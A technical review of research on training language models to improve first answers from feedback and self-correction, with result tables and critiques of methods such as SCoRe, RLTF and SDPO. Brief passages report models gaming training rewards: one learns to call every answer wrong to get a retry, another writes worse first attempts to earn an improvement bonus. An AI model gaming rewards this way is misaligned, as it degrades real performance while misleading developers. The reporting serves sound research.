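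| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first / final | Llama-3-8B, first / final | Qwen2.5-7B, first / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% / 52.4% | 28.7% / 26.6% | 32.7% / 32.8% |
| Single-turn | 61.6% / 62.4% | 32.4% / 32.4% | 34.7% / 35.5% |
| Plain two-turn | 62.1% / 64.0% | 33.3% / 35.4% | 35.8% / 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 35.2% | 34.8% / 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% / 65.2% | 35.1% / 36.7% | 36.3% / 38.3% |

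The result for first answers holds up well, with SCoRe's scoring within half a point of those from single-turn training on all three models. SCoRe's advantage over plain two-turn training is less certain. Jiang and colleagues found that the plain two-turn model quickly stopped changing its answers, as in the original experiment, but its final answers were about as accurate as SCoRe's on two of the three models.

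The main exception is PAG, whose first answers on Llama-3-8B scored 2.7 points higher than those from single-turn training. Practice at judging solutions may have helped the model write them. But each method was trained only once, so the gain could also be luck, and on the smallest model it was only 0.6 points.

PAG rewards each step only for its own result. When Jiang and colleagues also rewarded the model's judgment of its first answer based on the second answer, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that always gave it another attempt.

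#### Smaller models

SCoRe's first stage can fail on a small model. When Cho and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B for programming, the penalty on first answers grew until training broke down and the reward fell to zero. They suspect that the model's two answers were so similar that a penalty meant to keep the first from changing also kept the second from changing. When the model's second answer was wrong, its text was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

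To test this, they fine-tuned the same model to give different second answers, and the first stage no longer broke down. Jiang and colleagues ran SCoRe on the instruction-tuned version of the same model without such a failure, so size alone isn't the cause.

CoCoS, the alternative that Cho and colleagues propose, credits both answers with a mix of first-answer quality and improvement. On MBPP, the Qwen model's first-answer score rose from 9.0% to 45.0% with CoCoS, but most of that rise probably restored an ability the model already had. The 9.0% comes from a version that the researchers had fine-tuned on other code and tested without examples. The original model scored 43.8% when its prompt included three worked examples.

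CoCoS improved first answers by 1.2 points for Qwen, 1.8 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 29.6 for Llama-3.2-1B, relative to the original models with worked examples. The Llama gain is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to attribute to self-correction because the experiment includes no single-turn reinforcement learning for comparison.

Cho and colleagues trained a version only on second answers. With Qwen, its first answers scored 46.4%, slightly above CoCoS, and its second answers 48.6%. With DeepSeek-Coder, its first answers scored 36.4% and its second answers 55.4%. So the two scores don't always rise together, even when the second prompt contains no new information. This may be because the DeepSeek model had not yet learned to make full use of its first attempt.

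### When the second prompt carries information

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart. In this experiment, by contrast, the second prompt includes the result of the model's first attempt, either the chart its code drew or the error message.

Training only on second answers again improved first answers, raising an automatic score for text, color, layout and chart type from 75.2 to 79.8. After a further stage that trained both answers, and with a richer reward, the finished model scored 83.5 on first attempts and 84.8 on second ones. A version with single-turn training scored 84.3 on its only attempt, so here too training with an extra turn did not produce better first answers than single-turn training.

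Informative feedback didn't prevent collapse either. When Tang and colleagues trained both answers from the start and rewarded only the final result, the model repeated its code unchanged in 46.9% of cases. They explain that the model used the feedback poorly and its revisions made working charts worse on average, so repeating the code had a higher expected reward.

They also tried adding a small bonus of 0.1 whenever the second chart beat the first. The first chart had no separate reward, and both answers shared the credit. The model learned to write much worse first answers: only 64.5% of its first programs ran, down from 91.8% without the bonus, while 96.0% of its second programs ran. A developer who tracked only the improvement between turns would have considered the training very successful, because 87.5% of charts got better.

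#### Rewarding only the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model's explanation of its failure rather than either of its answers. When the model fails a task, it is told so and asked for a short explanation of what went wrong. It then tries again with the explanation in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards only the explanation's tokens.

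The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the model had to choose and fill in function calls, the commands a model uses to operate software. In the second, Countdown, it had to write an equation that reaches a target from three or four given numbers. The tests had 12,000 and 15,000 questions, so sampling error is small. The table gives five of the ten results. Only failed answers got a second attempt, so the recovery rates can be calculated.

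| Model and task | First answer, before → after | Recovery rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, function calls | 32.6% → 48.6% | 3% → 8% |
| Qwen2-7B, function calls | 66.4% → 72.2% | 9% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, function calls | 64.9% → 68.7% | 17% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% → 34.9% | 4% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% → 41.6% | 9% → 15% |

First answers improved for every model, by an average of 7.8 points on function calls and 12.3 on Countdown. Accuracy after two attempts rose by 9.0 and 16.0 points, so most of the benefit appeared on the first attempt. Neither answer received any reward, so the gain in first answers must have come through the shared weights, which makes this the clearest case of spillover among these experiments.

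Better formatting explains only a small part of the gain. Qwen2-1.5B gained 16.0 points on function calls, 12.6 from choosing the right function more often and 3.4 from making fewer format errors. The share of answers with wrong parameters didn't change.

Bensal and colleagues' checks on other tests don't support their suggestion that practice at reflection improved the models' reasoning in general. After training on Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 84.2% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 42.3% to 40.3% on MATH, and most other scores barely moved. It seems more likely that the explanations taught the models something about the task, such as which function suits which request. A model that has learned to write "use every number exactly once" after a failure may also follow that rule from the start.

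The experiment's prompt told the model that it had failed, so this isn't self-correction in the strict sense. The experiment also had no single-turn run on the same questions, so we can't tell whether rewarding the explanation helps first answers more than rewarding right answers would.

### Reflection within a single reply

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they reply, and they often keep checking an answer after reaching it. The user sees only the final reply, so a correction made in the chain of thought improves the first answer the user gets. It is still useful to know whether training makes the model better at reaching the right answer immediately or at catching its mistakes before it replies.

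In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every candidate answer in the reasoning, and called the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidates.

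Other work finds similar behavior. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined what the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ do after reaching an answer. It found that QwQ repaired none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong, and that most of the checking repeated earlier reasoning. In *FoE* (2026), researchers inserted a hint that something had gone wrong early in the reasoning. Models made a true correction 67.1% of the time within the first solution, but in later solutions they mostly pretended to correct themselves or refused to.

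#### What reflection in the training data teaches

Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning written by stronger models. They made six datasets by cutting each piece of reasoning off after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered about half as many questions as the one with the least (3,405 against 6,754).

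The models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average when the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B. More accurate first candidates contributed 3.75 points of that gain, and better correction contributed 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes the model to several ways of solving the same problem.

However, the training data included only reasoning in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. Most of the reflections therefore probably confirmed an answer that was already right, leaving the models few corrections to learn from.

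In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues collected two pieces of reasoning for each of about 6,000 problems, one that corrected a mistake and one in which every candidate answer was right. They varied the share of training problems that came with a correction from 0% to 100%. The chance that a wrong candidate would lead to a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. Final accuracy didn't depend on the share either, so the mistakes in the training data did no visible harm.

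The mistakes in that data came from Qwen3-8B rather than the models being trained, the same mismatch that undermined Pair-SFT. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own reasoning. Yet Kang and colleagues found the same pattern of gains when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First candidate answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

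The checking is still useful at the time of the reply. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer, the model's average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and it used 29.9% fewer tokens. Some of that loss may come from the detector stopping too early, but a developer who wants the best first answer would do better to let the model finish checking.

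## How to turn a corrected answer into training for the first answer

In most of the experiments so far, a successful repair could improve first answers only indirectly, through the shared weights. Several newer methods deliberately train the model to respond to the original request alone as it does when it can also see the feedback. In the prime-number conversation, that means making 77 more likely directly after x0.

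### Fine-tuning on corrected answers

The simplest way is to delete the first answer and the feedback, then fine-tune on the second answer as a reply to the original request. With a right-or-wrong reward, the loss is

−r1 × log π(y1 | x0).

Here r1 acts as a filter, so researchers often call this rejection sampling. The second answer has to make sense on its own. Training on "You're right, 1 isn't a prime, so the sum is 77" as a first answer would teach the model to agree with a correction that nobody has made. The developer should ask for a complete new answer or cut such remarks.

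*MulFeRL* included this kind of fine-tuning as a baseline, training Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 math problems and averaging its single-attempt accuracy over eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers raised the average from 30.2% to 32.1%, and a version that also used answers refined after a critique reached 33.6%. GRPO reached 39.6% without written feedback.

The method did better in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), which used 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Fine-tuning the model on successful programs it wrote after seeing feedback raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 42.7%, close to GRPO's 41.2%.

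One limit is that a failed revision has r1 = 0, so it teaches the model nothing. Another is that every successful revision gets the same weight, whether the model usually misses the question or usually gets it right.

#### Adding a reflection

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. When a first attempt does poorly, the model is given feedback and writes a reflection on how to improve. It then makes a second attempt from the original request and the reflection. GRPO trains the model on both attempts and the reflection, while fine-tuning trains it to produce successful second attempts from the original request alone. Useful reflections are also stored in a memory that the model can use when writing later ones.

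The table shows the final reward on three tasks. In FrozenLake, the model must cross a grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, it must push boxes to their targets. In HotpotQA, it must answer questions that require several searches. So that both methods used similar amounts of computation, the model made ten attempts per task in single-turn training, and five first attempts and five second attempts in the experiential method.

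| Model and task | Single-turn training | Experiential method | Experiential method without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The largest gain was in Sokoban. Shi and colleagues didn't tell the model the rules of either game, so it had to work out what the symbols and moves meant. A reflection that correctly states a rule applies to every later puzzle, so it helps first attempts much more than a correction to one answer does.

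Shi and colleagues compare two variants, one without reflection and one without memory. In the variant without reflection, the model saw its failed attempt and a general instruction to do better. On FrozenLake with Qwen3-4B, this variant did worse than single-turn training. Both variants keep the fine-tuning step, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from fine-tuning and how much from spillover.

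### Reinforcement learning on the revised answer

Song and colleagues developed a method, reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation (RLTF-SD), that also learns from failed revisions. It aims to maximize first-attempt accuracy, the expected reward for answers drawn from π(· | x0). But the revised answers come from π(· | x1), which produces right answers more often.

The textbook way to correct for this is an importance weight,

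W(y1) = π(y1 | x0) / π(y1 | x1).

Averaged over answers from π(· | x1), the weighted reward is

Σ π(y | x1) × [π(y | x0) / π(y | x1)] × R(y) = Σ π(y | x0) × R(y),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y to the original request. The right-hand side is first-attempt accuracy. Suppose the model answers 77 with probability 0.25 before the correction and 0.95 after it. The weight for 77 is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26, and the average weighted reward is 0.95 × 0.26 = 0.25, as it should be. The gradient is also right on average, provided that the model could still give any of its possible first answers after the feedback.

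However, the average update is then the same as in single-turn training. The weight reduces the influence of exactly those answers that the feedback made more likely.

The weight also becomes very noisy for long answers, because it is a product of one probability ratio per token. Each ratio averages 1. If the ratios are independent and the square of each averages 1.01, the squared weight averages 1.01 to the power of the number of tokens, which is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000. Almost all answers would then have weights close to zero, and a rare answer with a huge weight would dominate the update.

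Song and colleagues measured the problem on AIME 2024. The two policies' probabilities for a token differed by an average of 0.13 on the logarithmic scale, or about 14%. For a whole answer the average difference was 142, a factor of roughly 10^62. Clipping the ratios to a narrow range still left training unstable, so they dropped the weight and used the update

(r1 − b) × ∇log π(y1 | x0),

where b is the baseline. As an estimate of the single-turn gradient, this is biased. Song and colleagues consider the bias mild compared with the noise it removes. The bias is arguably also what makes the method useful, since it pulls first answers towards the ones the model gives after feedback.

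#### Why the baseline should come from the first answers

GRPO would normally set b to the average reward of the second answers. Suppose second answers succeed 95% of the time and each group has eight. All eight succeed or all eight fail in

0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸ ≈ 66%

of groups, and those groups give no update, however bad the first answers are. Better feedback makes this worse. At a success rate of 99%, 92% of groups give no update.

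RLTF-SD instead sets b to the average reward of the first answers. If two of the eight first answers were right, b is 0.25, so a successful revision gets +0.75 and a failed one gets −0.25. As first answers improve, b rises towards 1 and successful revisions get less weight. When all eight first answers are wrong, b is 0, so a successful revision gets +1 and a failed one gets 0, as in rejection sampling.

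Another option is to compare each second answer with its own first answer, using r1 − r0. But this gives no update when both answers are right, and it is noisier than comparing with the average of eight first answers. If first answers are right 25% of the time, the variance of a single r0 is 0.19, compared with 0.02 for the average of eight.

Song and colleagues tested these choices on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. The first-answer baseline did better than the second-answer baseline, and rejection sampling did worse than both. In the full method, ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning continues alongside self-distillation, with a tenth of the weight.

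### Learning to predict the critique

Song and colleagues' other method, RLTF-FM (feedback modeling), trains on the critique instead of the revised answer. The model sees the request and its first answer, with a prompt asking for a critique, and learns to predict what the critic wrote:

loss = −log π(c0 | critique prompt, x0, y0).

Training adds this loss, weighted by 0.2, to the ordinary multi-turn objective. The added loss treats the first answer as fixed text, so it doesn't directly make that answer more or less likely.

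Learning to criticize could improve the model's own answers, though the reason isn't obvious. In one Knights and Knaves example, the critic objected that the model had assumed one character was truthful without proof. To predict that objection, the model has to recognize circular reasoning, and the same internal features could help it avoid such reasoning when it writes an answer.

The critique also supplies a target for every token when the reward provides very little information. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, as the untrained model did on Binary Matrix, it needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate even one component of the reward gradient reliably. Song and colleagues prove that rewards can leave some directions in the model's internal representation almost untrained and that critiques can train them. The proof covers a simplified model early in training, when its attempts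 still come from the original policy.

### Results for first answers

The table compares both methods with the better of ordinary single-turn and multi-turn GRPO. All scores are for first answers, and the two writing tests use a scale from 1 to 10.

| Task | Better GRPO result | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
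| Shortest Path | 0.385 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path are far too large to be sampling noise. RLTF-FM's leads of 4.1 and 5.8 points on MATH500 are probably real too, since each score averages 32 answers per problem. But RLTF-SD's leads of about 2 points there could easily come from differences between training runs. The largest difference on AIME amounts to less than one problem out of 30.

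The gap between first-answer and second-answer scores shows how much of the benefit of feedback has carried over to first answers. On Knights and Knaves, RLTF-FM scored 0.880 on first answers and 0.910 after a critique, so the critique added little. On MATH500 with DAPO training, the same method scored 0.567 on first answers and 0.771 after a critique. Every Knights and Knaves puzzle calls for the same kind of reasoning, so a critique of one applies to the next. In competition mathematics, a critique often concerns a detail of one problem, which may explain why first answers still lack most of its benefit.

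Much of the improvement on LitBench may come from learning what the judge scores highly rather than from new skill. Song and colleagues also tried a method that rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, and it scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above both kinds of GRPO. The same method scored below the untrained model on WritingBench.

#### Verdicts instead of critiques

Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was incorrect" (or "correct"). With RLTF-SD, this made both first and second answers worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The same change made almost no difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves under ordinary multi-turn GRPO. The information in a critique seems to matter much more for first answers when the training method can pass it to them.

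#### Training on explanations alone

RLTF-FM still rewards the model's answers, so its gains could depend on combining that reward with feedback modeling. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested training on explanations alone. Qwen3.5-4B attempted real software-engineering tasks, saw the available feedback and wrote an account of which decisions had mattered and why. It was then fine-tuned only on the tokens of that account, with no reward and no training on the attempt itself.

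On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the share solved rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates. The model wrote no account during the test, so the gain was in its ordinary attempts. GRPO, which only rewards attempts, reached 48.0% after 40 updates. The six-task difference is too small to rank the methods, but it shows that a method that never rewards attempts can do about as well as GRPO. This method also scored 49.2% without the final verdict, perhaps because the model had already run tests during its attempts.

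Light and colleagues suggest that the learning signal reaches the recorded actions through attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. After ten updates, the method had made 32% of correct steps more likely, compared with 21% of incorrect ones. GRPO raised about 44% of correct steps and 45% of incorrect ones. (GPT-6 Astra judged which steps were correct.)

The paper also reports that the method can learn from tasks with no initial successes. On two tasks where the original model had failed all 64 attempts, the solve rate rose to 1.75% and 3.29%. This evidence is weak, because a model with a true success rate of 4% would still fail all 64 attempts about 7% of the time.

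### Scoring the first answer in hindsight

All the methods above need the model to write something after the feedback. A cheaper option is to return to the first answer and measure how the feedback changes the probability of each token in it. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this with the hindsight policy, π(· | x0, c0). They give token i of the first answer the advantage

A_i = log π(token i | x0, c0, earlier tokens) − log π(token i | x0, earlier tokens),

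where the earlier tokens are the part of the answer before it. A positive value means that the token looks better in light of the feedback, and training makes it more likely.

In the earlier example, the user wanted only YES or NO and the model answered "YES, water is wet". If the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.9 with or without the complaint in its context, the advantage of "YES" is zero. But if the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.02, the comma's advantage is log(0.02/0.6) = −3.4, so training discourages the model from continuing. The user never has to write the correct answer, and the part that was already right stays as it was.

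Averaged over the tokens the model might write at that point, the advantage equals

−KL(π(· | x0) ‖ π(· | x0, c0)).

It is zero only when the feedback changes nothing. Training on these advantages therefore has the same average effect as self-distillation, which moves the model's predictions without feedback towards its predictions with feedback. Hübotter and colleagues developed this approach for tasks with automatic feedback and call it Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

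#### Scoring compared with imitation

Scoring takes one pass over existing text, while imitating a revised answer requires generating one first. Scoring also lets the model learn from every first answer, including those it couldn't repair. But scoring can only evaluate how an answer continues from what the model has already written, whereas a revised answer can take a different approach. In its basic form, scoring also has no separate check on correctness, so if the feedback makes a wrong token more likely, training reinforces that token.

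On LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 42.7% for fine-tuning on revised programs and 41.2% for GRPO. Average scores on unrelated benchmarks fell by 1.1 points with SDPO and 2.1 with fine-tuning. The models trained against half of each problem's tests and were evaluated on all of them, so the LiveCodeBench scores seem to measure learning on practiced problems rather than transfer to new ones.

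Hübotter and colleagues also ran experiments on science and tool use, with separate questions for training and testing. There was no written feedback, so they showed the model a successful attempt at the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better on biology with both models.

The choice of what to put in view made a large difference. After 60 training steps on LiveCodeBench, accuracy was as follows:

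| Shown to the model when it scores its answer | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt at the same problem | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the first answer | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, SDPO did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%. Much of its advantage therefore depended on having a right answer from another attempt. Including the first answer hurt performance because it biased the model towards what it had already written. Before training, 30% of revisions made with the first answer in view produced the same test output as that answer, compared with 10% of revisions made without it.

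The method also needs a stable target, because the same network acts as both learner and teacher and each update changes the target. When the teacher always used the latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher gave 48.8%, and using a copy whose weights moved slowly away from the original gave 50.6%.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model that uses feedback poorly has a poor hindsight policy to learn from.

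#### When scoring misses the mistake

SDPO assumes that the hindsight policy's token probabilities change where the answer goes wrong. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, using wrong answers to logic puzzles and math problems. They marked the first error in each answer, showed the model a correct reference solution, and compared how much its token probabilities changed just after the error with how much they changed in error-free parts of the same answer.

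Showing the model the reference solution had little effect. Across three models and three problem sets, the extra shift at the error ranged from −0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations. Averaged over a whole answer, the signal didn't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same problem.

When the models were given a critique written by GPT-5.2 instead, the shift was between 0.63 and 1.20 standard deviations, and the wrong tokens became less likely. GPT-5.2 had the same reference solution, but it is also a much stronger model. When each model wrote its own critique, the shift was smaller, between 0.13 and 0.54. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes a search, which a model does when it writes a critique but not when it only scores an answer.

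This fits Kara and Ersoy's finding that self-distillation works better from critiques than from reference solutions. It also suggests that a correction that names the error, such as "1 is not a prime number", works better for this method than the right answer alone. But a signal that doesn't identify the error can still help, since SDPO improved accuracy with only a successful attempt as context.

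### How self-distillation can make answers worse

On average, SDPO's answers to the science and tool-use questions were less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues present this as more efficient reasoning, and in their example the longer answer keeps repeating itself. But in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that mathematical performance can drop by up to 40% when reasoning gets shorter.

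They trace the loss to missing expressions of uncertainty. A model that can see the solution doesn't need to write "wait" or try another approach, so the learner picks up confidence that isn't justified without the solution. In their experiments, rich information improved results quickly when training covered a narrow set of tasks, but it harmed performance on unfamiliar problems. This may be why SDPO scores well when the test resembles the training questions.

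*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a related explanation from earlier work. The extra information used in training is specific to one question or conversation, and the learner doesn't have it at test time, so it can learn only an average of what the informed versions would do. Suppose users make the same request, and after the first answer half say "shorter, please" and half say "more detail, please". The hindsight policy can fit its answer to each user's follow-up, but the learner has only the request, and no single first answer suits everyone.

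Training can also collapse. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter agent's entropy rose from 0.009 to 1.27 within 12 steps of self-distillation, so its choices became far more random. Its success rate on the validation tasks fell from 13.3% at step 5 to zero at step 15. According to the paper, the agent spread its probability widely because it couldn't reproduce the target behavior without the extra information.

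The same paper reports runs that trained models on attempts made with guidance in view. One run updated the model without the guidance, using importance weights to correct for the difference, and performance collapsed both with and without guidance. Another updated the model only with the guidance still in view, and success rates rose in both conditions. So spillover from guided training can sometimes work better than training the unguided model directly.

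Collapse can also take the opposite form, where the model converges on too few ways of reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* calls this the dominant failure in the field and says the outcome depends on which tokens receive the signal, what information the teacher has, and how the guidance changes during training. *DemoPSD* (2026) adds that the model may copy tokens that only make sense with the hidden information, such as a number taken from the solution. One remedy, RLSD, uses the reward to determine whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and the hindsight signal only to set the size of the change for each token.

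### Using feedback only when every first answer fails

*MulFeRL* uses feedback only when all eight of the model's first answers to a question are wrong. GPT-4o then writes one critique of the whole group, and the model answers eight more times with the critique in a reserved slot in its reasoning. The model gets up to two such rounds.

If the new group is mixed, GRPO compares the answers within it. If all the new answers are right, GRPO has nothing to compare, so *MulFeRL* adds a contrastive loss:

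−log σ(τ × [s(right answer, with the new critique) − s(wrong answer, without it) − γ]).

Here s measures how far training has raised an answer's log-probability per token above a reference model's, σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and τ and γ are constants. The loss falls as the successful answers gain probability relative to the previous round's failed answers.

The table shows average accuracy on the eight benchmarks, with one answer per question and no feedback during the test.

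| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| SDPO | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| RLTF-FM | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| *MulFeRL* | 46.3% | 68.4% |

SDPO and RLTF-FM barely differ from GRPO here, although the papers that introduced them reported large gains. The tests here are mostly mathematics, where Song and colleagues also found smaller gains, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The published gains are not a reliable guide to results on a new task.

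*MulFeRL* trains on successful revisions with the critique still in the context, so it never directly rewards a corrected answer given x0 alone. In the first feedback round, the contrastive loss makes the failed answers less likely given x0, but it can make the corrected ones more likely only indirectly. The revision context leaves out the failed answers, so it differs from the test context mainly by including the critique. That similarity may help what the model learns from revisions carry over to its first answers.

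Of the parts tested, the feedback rounds mattered most. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 78.7% on MATH500. Without the feedback rounds, the score fell to 70.8%, the same as GRPO. Without the contrastive loss, it was 76.1%, and with the critique in the ordinary prompt instead of the reserved slot, it was 77.7%.

Allowing more feedback rounds during training improved Qwen3-4B's first answers quickly at first, but the gains leveled off while the time per training step kept growing. The leveling off is expected, because an extra round helps only with questions on which every answer in all previous rounds has failed. The quality of the critic made a clearer difference. The eight-benchmark average was 65.6% when the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote the critiques and 68.4% when GPT-4o did. Even with the weaker critic, the method scored higher than GRPO, whereas SDPO and RLTF-FM both scored slightly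 lower than GRPO with that critic.

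## What changes when the corrections come from real users

Most of the feedback in the experiments above came from test programs, fixed phrases or language models acting as critics, and it was usually right. A developer who trains on logged conversations can't assume that users' feedback is right. The user's next message may be a correction, a new question or a mistake, and there is no answer key to show which.

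### What the logs contain

Much of the research uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to let their logs be shared in return for free access. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Of the messages after the opening request, about 55% started something new, 36% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, 7% repeated the request without feedback, and 2% praised the answer. More than half of the follow-ups therefore didn't comment directly on the previous answer.

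Feedback is difficult to pick out automatically. Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled every user message in 109 conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini to label the same messages. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it labeled as feedback contained none.

Praise can also be misleading. In LMSYS, another public collection, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that many prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model do something harmful, and that users praised it for complying. A developer who reinforces every praised answer could undo some of the model's safety training.

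Many users don't reply. WildFeedback is a subset of WildChat that other researchers selected for signs of dissatisfaction and requests for revision. About 6,000 of its roughly 20,000 conversations end after one answer. Those answers may contain errors too, but training on follow-ups can't correct them.

The logged answers are also old. Those in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and a model that wouldn't make GPT-3.5's arithmetic mistakes would learn little from a complaint about them. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training. This solves the problem of outdated answers, but the user's next message was a response to the original answer, not the new one.

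### Training on 14,000 real conversations

In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues at ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich reported a direct test of learning from such logs. They split the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations in which the user had replied at least once into about 50,000 interactions, each containing the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. They trained four models on these with SDPO, which compares the probability of each token in the answer with and without that message in the context.

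The table shows scores before and after training. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The hard prompts in Arena-Hard are mostly about mathematics and coding. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
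|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference tuning | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

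Most of these changes are too small to mean much individually. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points is about six prompts, which is less than the standard error. Qwen3-4B's loss on hard prompts is about one standard error. But AlpacaEval and IFEval scores rose for all four models, which would be unlikely if training had done nothing. The only large gain is Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, and tuning may account for part of it, because Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the learning rate by trying four values on that model.

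Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 unfiltered conversations drawn at random from WildChat had little benefit but did no serious damage. AlpacaEval rose only to 50.7 and IFEval to 84.5, while the score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The lack of damage is partly because changes of subject have little effect on SDPO's updates. If the model drafts an email and the user then asks for 27 × 4, the question barely changes the probability of any word in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Sometimes a change of subject acted as weak approval, especially for tokens the model had been unsure about. This could slightly reinforce an error if the user moves on without noticing it.

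Plain fine-tuning on the logged answers was much worse. It cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. A drop is expected when a newer model copies an older one's answers, including those that users had complained about. The drop also shows that SDPO's gains didn't come from imitating ChatGPT.

#### What the gains say about first answers

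In all of these tests, the model gives one answer to a new request, so training did change first answers. But at most 14,000 of the 50,000 interactions involved the model's opening answer in a conversation. The rest involved later replies, often with earlier complaints visible to the model. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from training on those later replies.

A higher win rate also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a judge can prefer an answer for its tone or layout even if it contains the same errors as the alternative. On IFEval and MMLU-Pro, which have right and wrong answers, the largest gain for any model was 1.3 points.

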